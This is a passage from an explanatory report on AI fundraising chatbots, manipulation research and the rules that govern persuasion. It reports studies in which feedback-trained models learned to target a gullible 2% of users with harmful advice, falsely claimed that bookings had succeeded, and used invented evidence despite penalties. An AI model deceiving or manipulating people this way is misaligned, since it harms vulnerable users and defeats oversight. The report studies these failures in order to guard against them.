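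None of these experiments involved donations, and apart from the test of product descriptions, their audiences were simulated. Unlike a simulated juror, a donor can look up the charity and find that its deadline is false. The AI that beat the professional canvassers talked to real people, but it followed written instructions, so that trial doesn't show what training on donations would do. We can be fairly confident that rewarding persuasion alone can make a model more deceptive, but we don't know how large the effect would be with real donors.

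### When only a few people are susceptible

Average results can look good even when a small group is seriously harmed. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models to get positive ratings from simulated users. In one task, these users asked a therapy chatbot about problems such as a temptation to use drugs. Most rewarded sensible advice, but 2% rewarded encouragement to give in. The researchers gave this 2% descriptions implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage them to give in while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

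Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't detect this. A charity could miss something similar even if it read a sample of its chatbot's conversations. Suppose the chatbot misleads 2% of the people it talks to and gets an extra $20 from each of them. Donations rise by an average of 40 cents per person asked, which would look like an excellent result in a split test. If the charity reads 50 conversations chosen at random, it has about a 36% chance of seeing none of the misleading ones.

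The people most likely to believe a false deadline, or to feel unable to end a chat, may be lonely, confused or very old. A system can find them without knowing anyone's age, by learning that one way of asking works on people who write long, apologetic replies.

Williams and colleagues also show how short-term feedback can reward deception. In another task, a chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error message hidden from the user. Users gave it poor ratings when it admitted the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. They would have rated it very differently at the end of the trip, but donors seldom get a similar chance to find out whether they were misled.

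### Penalties and filters

Wei and colleagues tried penalizing manipulation during training. A second model looked for 11 misleading or coercive tactics, and each one it found reduced the reward by a fixed amount. This more than halved the use of these tactics, but the models' persuasiveness rose by only about a quarter during training. The penalty worked better against coercion than against distortion and invented evidence. The best results came from showing the model examples of honest persuasion by a stronger model before applying the penalty.

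Telling the models which tactics to avoid had little lasting effect when the reward still depended only on the juror's belief. Sometimes a model wrote in its reasoning that a tactic was off limits, then used it in its message to the juror. After being trained to identify invented evidence, the models did so almost perfectly, but they used bad tactics nearly as often as before.

A penalty also discourages only what the charity can detect. In the booking task, Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk people out of making them, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel in bad weather. A charity that penalized false statements might similarly end up with a chatbot that makes people feel selfish without saying anything false.

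Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026), in *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, tried correcting a donation objective directly. They trained a fundraising agent using the *Persuasion for Good* chats and simulated donors. Its reward was roughly

0.4 × agreement + 0.4 × donation − 0.2 × change of mind

The last term penalized the agent when people agreed to give and then backed out. With the penalty, fewer people backed out and donations were slightly higher. This suggests that a charity wouldn't always have to give up money to get fewer reluctant promises.

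However, the rewards were predictions from the text of the conversation, and they weren't very accurate. The predictors explained about 16% of the variation in donations in the original chats, 6% of the variation in changes of mind and 1% of the variation in agreement. A charity would face the same difficulty if it tried to predict refunds from early signs instead of waiting a year to count them.

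The penalty also has a flaw, because an agent can reduce the number of people who back out either by not pushing reluctant people to agree or by making it harder for them to back out once they have. Both approaches earn the same reward, but the second is worse for donors. Refunds in the formula for *V* have the same flaw, since a charity can reduce them by hiding the refund form.

### People who want to give and people who can't refuse

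Fundraisers can optimize who receives a request as well as how it is worded. For *Optimal Targeting in Fundraising* (2021), Cagala, Glogowsky and colleagues worked with a Catholic fundraiser in a German city that writes to all resident church members every year. In 2014 they randomly added three flower cards with envelopes to some of the letters, at an extra cost of €1.16 per letter. Among 2,354 past donors, the cards increased the average gift by about €1.22, barely covering their cost.

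But the averages concealed large differences. The researchers estimate that the most responsive 5% of past donors gave at least €18 more because of the cards, while the least responsive 5% gave at least €11 less. They used machine learning to work out who should get cards, from information such as past gifts and the number of restaurants and churches near a person's home. In principle, the rule is to send cards to a person with characteristics *x* if

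*δ*(*x*) > *c*

where *δ*(*x*) is the expected increase in her gift and *c* is the cost of the cards. The resulting rule chose a third of past donors. The researchers estimate that using it would have raised about 14% more, after costs, than sending cards to all past donors or to none. Among 17,425 people who had never given, the rule chose only 1.4% and raised no extra money.

Everyone received a letter asking for a donation, and the rule determined only who also got cards. The study doesn't show why the cards worked. Someone who gives €18 more may love the flowers or hate owing anyone a favor, and the algorithm treats her as a good target either way. The gains persisted when the study included the following year's donations, which is some evidence that the cards didn't put people off, but it didn't measure how anyone felt. A charity that cared about discomfort could send cards only when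 *δ*(*x*) exceeds *c* plus the discomfort they would cause that person, if it could estimate that discomfort.

This kind of targeting is worrying when the technique is pressure. Suppose Anna and Ben would each give $20 to a solicitor at the door. If they received a letter instead, Anna would still give $20, but Ben would give nothing. A system that predicts who will give at the door ranks them equally, while one that targets the people whose giving increases most because of a visit will send the solicitor to Ben.

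This is good advice for the charity, which has no reason to pay someone to visit Anna. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023), a study of reminders to renew student aid, makes the general point that the choice of whom to nudge should ideally depend on how much the nudge changes people's behavior, rather than on their predicted behavior. But if the nudge is an awkward conversation, the people whose behavior it changes most may be those who find it hardest to say no.

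Ben may have a better reason for giving only at the door, such as never opening his mail or liking to ask questions before he gives. The charity could find out with the refusal test, which checks whether people like him still give when a visit is easy to decline. Training the targeting system only on requests that are easy to decline would make it much better at finding people who want to give.

The website DonorsChoose has a simpler way to find willing donors. *Donor Retention in Online Crowdfunding Communities* (2015) used information from people's first donations to predict who would give again, and proposed focusing marketing on those likely to return. Most of these donors are probably more like Anna than Ben, because nobody was standing in front of them when they gave.

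### Asking fewer people

Optimization can also spare people requests they don't want. Under the rule for the flower cards, two-thirds of past donors and nearly everyone else would not have received a gift that might have made them feel indebted. The rule excluded them only because the cards cost money, without taking their comfort into account.

Emails cost almost nothing, so the same reasoning gives a different answer. Suppose a charity has 10,000 people on its list. An email has a 5% chance of bringing in a $40 gift from each of 1,000 people, and a 0.05% chance from each of the other 9,000. Emailing everyone raises $2,180 on average, and emailing only the first group raises $2,000. The shorter list raises more per person asked ($2.00 instead of 22 cents), but a charity that wants to maximize its total will email everyone, because each email to the second group brings in an average of two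 cents.

If each of those emails causes five cents' worth of annoyance, the charity should not send them under the fuller objective. It would send 90% fewer emails and lose about 8% of the money. Software is well suited to this, since no fundraiser could judge 10,000 people one at a time. The charity would also miss four or five people in the second group who would have given, so it should give everyone an easy way to request emails.

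## Rules for AI systems that ask people for money

A charity that uses an AI fundraiser must already follow rules set by regulators, lawmakers and the company that built the model.

### Fundraising codes and the law

Britain tightened its fundraising rules after Olive Cooke, a 92-year-old from Bristol who had sold Remembrance poppies for most of her life, died in May 2015. Newspapers linked her death to the number of charities asking her for money. Her family said the charities were not to blame, but the body that then handled fundraising complaints found that 99 charities had held her details. A review that September recommended a new regulator, which took over the fundraising code in July 2016.

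The Fundraising Regulator's current *Code of Fundraising Practice* (2025) took effect on November 1, 2025. It isn't legally binding, but the regulator investigates complaints and usually publishes its findings when a charity has broken the code. The code bars fundraisers from putting "undue pressure" on anyone, approaching people with unreasonable persistence or ignoring a request to end an interaction. An earlier code, quoted in NDCS's *Fundraising code of practice quick access*, allowed "reasonable persuasion" but required fundraisers to stop if a person showed "by word or gesture" that they didn't want to continue. The new code replaces many such instructions with broad principles, partly to cover new methods.

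The rules on truth are more specific. A British charity can't say that a gift will help a particular child if it may spend the money on something else, so it could send the letter about Rokia only if it reserved the donations for her. It needs evidence for any claim that people are likely to take literally, including implied claims. It also can't take advantage of donors' mistakes, which seems to rule out profiting from a box they overlooked.

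The code also bars fundraisers from encouraging anyone to cancel or change an existing donation in favor of another charity, which could rule out one of the more defensible uses of AI. The chatbot that argued for mosquito nets was discussing money people hadn't yet given. If a charity used it to persuade someone to switch her monthly gift from a local hospice, the charity would break the code however good the chatbot's evidence was. The rule seems to protect charities from each other more than it protects donors.

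The code also covers people in vulnerable circumstances. Withers' *Fundraising Regulator issues guidance for donors in vulnerable circumstances* quotes the regulator's definition of vulnerability as being "especially susceptible to harm". According to the accountancy firm BHP (2025), charities must make appropriate checks before accepting a gift from someone who may not be able to decide whether to give. A fundraiser at the door may see that a man is confused, but a chatbot has only his messages, so it would have to notice signs such as a repeated question. It would then have to stop asking for money and pass him to a member of staff.

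American regulators have concentrated on pre-ticked boxes. On May 6, 2021, the Federal Election Commission (FEC) unanimously recommended that Congress require "affirmative consent" before a campaign repeats a gift, as The Hill's *FEC calls for ban on default recurring donation boxes* reported. The commission also wanted campaigns to send receipts, disclose the terms clearly and cancel repeat gifts on request. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Campaign Fundraising Tactic Enters Congressional Spotlight* quotes the commission as saying that people "regularly contacted" it about repeated charges and often didn't recall authorizing them. People who contact a regulator aren't typical donors, but their accounts support the evidence from donation records that some donors had overlooked the box.

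Congress did not act on the recommendation. Bleeding Heartland, an Iowa politics website, reports that in 2022 California became the first state to require affirmative consent for repeat campaign gifts. PolicyRisk's *Uncheck the Box Act* summarizes a newer federal bill, under which leaving a pre-checked box ticked would not count as consent and each receipt would have to give the date and amount of the next payment. PolicyRisk lists the bill only as introduced, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027. All these measures concern political donations, not gifts to charity.

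Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act could apply to a fundraising chatbot that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, lead her to a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate ban on exploiting age, disability or a person's social or economic situation also requires significant harm.

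In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission said that the harm can be financial or psychological, and that its scale, duration and reversibility matter. A chatbot that talked a confused pensioner out of his savings would probably break the law, but one that cost each donor a few euros probably wouldn't. Akbulut and colleagues measured harm below this threshold, partly because small harms to many individuals may add up to a large harm to society. Article 50 of the Act is easier to apply. It requires that people be able to tell they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious.

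### AI developers' rules

A developer's rules can affect every charity that uses its model. In its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI commits not to allow their use for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or for undermining human autonomy. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that these commitments are unchanged.

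OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent first, followed by avoiding harm, being honest and open, supporting people's agency, and taking care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. That definition resembles the reasons test.

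It is less clear whose intent a fundraising chatbot should follow. In OpenAI's terms, the charity is the developer, the donor is the user, and the developer's instructions generally outrank the user's. If the charity tells the chatbot to keep asking and the donor tells it to stop, faithfulness to human intent doesn't settle which of them it should obey. The ban on manipulation might settle it, but only if we agree that persistence is manipulative.

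OpenAI's new Spec, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, also wants the model to consider how a user might feel on reflection, since she might regret sending an angry email. But the model should not treat its prediction of what she might eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". Applied to giving, this would let a chatbot ask a woman who is about to donate $5,000 at midnight whether she would like to wait until morning, but not press her to give because it predicts that she would want to if she thought about it.

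Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude may appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and should not exploit psychological weaknesses. The constitution also gives a warning sign of manipulation that combines the awareness and regret tests: Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was influencing her, or she would be upset to find out.

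A charity can't instruct Claude to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, or to manipulate users against their interests by creating false urgency, exploiting their emotions or threatening them. But many people won't think to ask whether they are talking to an AI. It is also hard to say whether a $20 gift for mosquito nets is against a donor's interests, so the rule on manipulation is open to interpretation.

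These rules use the six tests roughly as follows:

| | Truth | Awareness | Refusal | Reasons | Regret | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK fundraising code | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Hardly | For vulnerable people |
| FEC recommendation | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Only with harm | Only with harm | Unclear | Only with harm | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Partly | Partly |
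| Anthropic's constitution | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the British code deals directly with how hard it is to say no to a fundraiser.

Developers' rules also help only if models follow them. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models, gave GPT-4.1 an average score of 79% for following OpenAI's rules and a lower score for avoiding political manipulation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% for following Anthropic's rules. Each score came from a judge model made by the same company as the model being tested. Newer models may do better, but OpenAI acknowledged again in October 2026 that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

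### Seven candidate rules

The giving experiments suggest some more concrete rules, and in some cases show roughly what each would cost a charity.

| Rule | Main tests | Likely loss of donations |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Say who is asking and for whom | Truth, awareness | Unknown; could be the AI's whole advantage |
| 2. Make no misleading claim about what a gift will do | Truth | Little or none, judging by matching offers |
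| 3. Never make repeat payment the default | Awareness | At least 11% for the campaigns studied |
| 4. Offer an easy refusal and stop after it | Refusal | 28% fewer donors for a local hospital at the door, probably a smaller loss in a chat |
| 5. Let people choose whether to see an emotional appeal | Reasons, regret | About 18% fewer donors in one experiment |
| 6. Confirm large or repeated gifts later | Regret | Unknown; depends on what happens if the donor doesn't reply |
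| 7. Record refunds, opt-outs and satisfaction beside revenue | Regret, interests | None directly |

Under the first rule, the chatbot would begin by stating that it is an AI, that it will ask for money, which charity the money is for and whether a company takes a share. Paid fundraisers in Britain must already explain how the charity will benefit before they take any money or ask for payment details. In one experiment, disclosure removed the whole gain from AI-assisted letters, but a charity might afford a smaller loss. The AI that competed with professional canvassers would still have slightly outperformed them if disclosure had removed two-thirds of its gain.

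A charity could enforce the second rule by giving the chatbot a list of approved facts and having software check every reply against it. The experiment with AI prosecutors similarly used a fixed list of evidence to identify invented claims. In Munich, the honest announcement of a large gift raised no less than the matching offers. Limiting a chatbot's claims might still reduce donations if it succeeds partly because of the number of facts it produces.

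The 11% in the third row covers only the switch from a monthly box to a weekly one, so a complete ban on repeat defaults would cost those campaigns more. But some of this money came from people who didn't know they were giving it, and charities have no claim to that part. EFF suggests a sensible exception for someone who has just clicked a link saying "become a monthly donor". The next page can preselect monthly payment because she has already asked for it.

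For the fourth rule, a "No, thank you" button could stay on the screen throughout the chat. After someone pressed it, the chatbot would thank her and end the conversation without making a smaller request or asking for her reasons. It would also need to recognize a refusal in words, such as "I'd rather not." If she instead raised an objection, such as "I don't trust charities with money," the chatbot could reasonably offer to explain how the charity spends its money. If she stops answering, it should treat that as a refusal too. The loss in the table comes from doorstep visits, where refusing is much harder than closing a browser window.

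We can estimate how much the fifth rule would reduce giving from the experiment in which most people preferred a video of growing grass to a war film. About 47% of people would have given if everyone had seen the war film, about 39% if everyone had seen the video they preferred, and 29% if nobody had seen the film. Letting people choose would therefore have kept about half of the film's effect on giving. A charity can't offer a choice before every sad sentence, so the rule should cover only strong material, such as graphic images or films of suffering. The description of that material should give people a fair idea of what they will see.

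The effect of the sixth rule depends heavily on whether the charity takes the money when a donor doesn't reply. Suppose 100 people each promise a chatbot that they will give $200 to a charity, and 10 of them have changed their minds a week later. The charity emails everyone, but 30 of the other 90 never open the message. If the charity takes the money only from people who confirm, it gets 60 gifts, losing 30 wanted gifts and preventing 10 unwanted ones. If it takes the money unless people cancel, and seven of the ten who changed their minds do so, it gets 93 gifts, of which three are unwanted. Taking the money unless donors cancel seems better for most gifts, but requiring confirmation seems better for very large gifts or donors who seemed confused.

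A British charity should hold the money until the week is over, because the Fundraising Regulator allows refunds only if the charity's own policy provides for them, the circumstances are exceptional or the donor has a right to one.

The seventh rule would have helped DanChurchAid, whose reminder led many more people to unsubscribe than to give. Charities should keep the same records for a plain request, for comparison, and survey people who refused.

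### Checking whether a chatbot follows the rules

One way to check a chatbot is to search its conversations for manipulative tactics. Akbulut and colleagues tested how much this reveals in nine studies on public policy, finance and health, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. About a third of the participants read cards that favored one side of a question, such as whether to support a policy. The rest chatted with the model, which had a hidden instruction to argue for one side. The researchers also told the model to use specific manipulative tactics with half of these people, and not to deceive the other half or invent information.

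Another model then searched the policy chats for eight tactics, including guilt, fear, false urgency and pressure to conform. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had asked for manipulation, and in 8.8% when they hadn't. Both kinds of chat changed opinions and increased willingness to sign a petition more than the cards did, but their effects did not differ detectably from each other. In finance and health, asking for manipulation did make the AI more persuasive on some measures, so how often the AI used these tactics did not consistently predict how persuasive it was.

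People in the policy studies could also donate part of a bonus ($3 in the United States) to a nonprofit, invented by the researchers, that shared their final opinion. Neither kind of chat had a detectable effect on donating. This is weak evidence about fundraising because the AI's task was to change people's opinions, not to raise money.

Opinions and behavior changed less in chats that contained appeals to guilt or fear, and opinions changed more in chats where the model maligned other people or made participants doubt what was going on around them. These are only correlations. The model may have appealed to guilt when people resisted, as the human persuaders in *Persuasion for Good* may have done.

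These results suggest that a regulator needs to look at both tactics and outcomes. If it only counted tactics, it could approve a chatbot that influences people in a way that isn't on its list. It could also miss harm by looking only at donations, since a chatbot could make thousands of people feel guilty without raising any more money.

Automated searches also make mistakes. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's 10,000 replies are manipulative, and the checking model flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. It will flag 180 replies that are manipulative and 490 that aren't, so a person still has to read the flagged replies.

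Charities can't rely only on simulated donors, either. In the Google study, the model used manipulative tactics more often with simulated people than with real ones. Results for participants in India also differed from those for British and American participants in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a chatbot that passed a test in Britain could behave differently, or affect people differently, in India.

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports that Google has added harmful manipulation to the dangers it tracks in new models. Its threshold concerns abilities that could lead to severe harm, so it is unlikely to cover a chatbot that pressures people into giving $5. An independent auditor would need to learn from the developer how the model was trained and from the charity who later asked for a refund, since neither can see the other's information.

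### Objections to strict rules

The most serious objection to strict rules is that they would harm the people charities help. If a charity that buys mosquito nets loses 18% of its donors by letting people skip its film, some children may go without nets.

A charity that gives up a technique on its own may lose gifts to competitors that still use it. If every charity followed the same rule, the charity might keep some of those gifts. But it would still lose the gifts that people wouldn't have made to any charity without the technique.

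An exemption for highly effective charities would be hard to apply, because almost every charity believes its work is important and a model can't verify this from the charity's instructions. It would also remove protection from the donors whose gifts matter most to the charity. Setting different standards for different rules seems more reasonable. The ban on repeat defaults mostly costs charities money that donors hadn't knowingly agreed to give. The case for making the choice about emotional appeals compulsory is weaker, because that choice costs charities gifts from people who knew what they were doing.

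People also differ in what they welcome. When Späth offered people a way to avoid further requests, a minority took it. Rules 4 and 5 allow for such differences by letting people choose.

An AI system could also try to infer what each person wants, and OpenAI's new Spec includes guidance on using past conversations for this purpose. If a woman once told her assistant that her mother had died of cancer, an AI fundraiser with access to that conversation could avoid sending her an upsetting appeal, or it could send her one on the anniversary of the death. A reasonable rule would let the AI use its guesses about people only to ask them less often or more gently, and let it ask more only if they have said they want it to.

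Finally, disclosure may do little. Defaults usually still work after people learn about them, and many people don't take in the notices they read. A notice also doesn't make it easier to refuse. The first rule therefore can't replace the others, even though requiring only a notice would be cheaper. Charities should also check whether people have taken in the notice. After the chat, they could ask a sample of people whether they had been talking to a person or an AI, and who would receive the money. If many of them didn't know, the notice would need to be more prominent.
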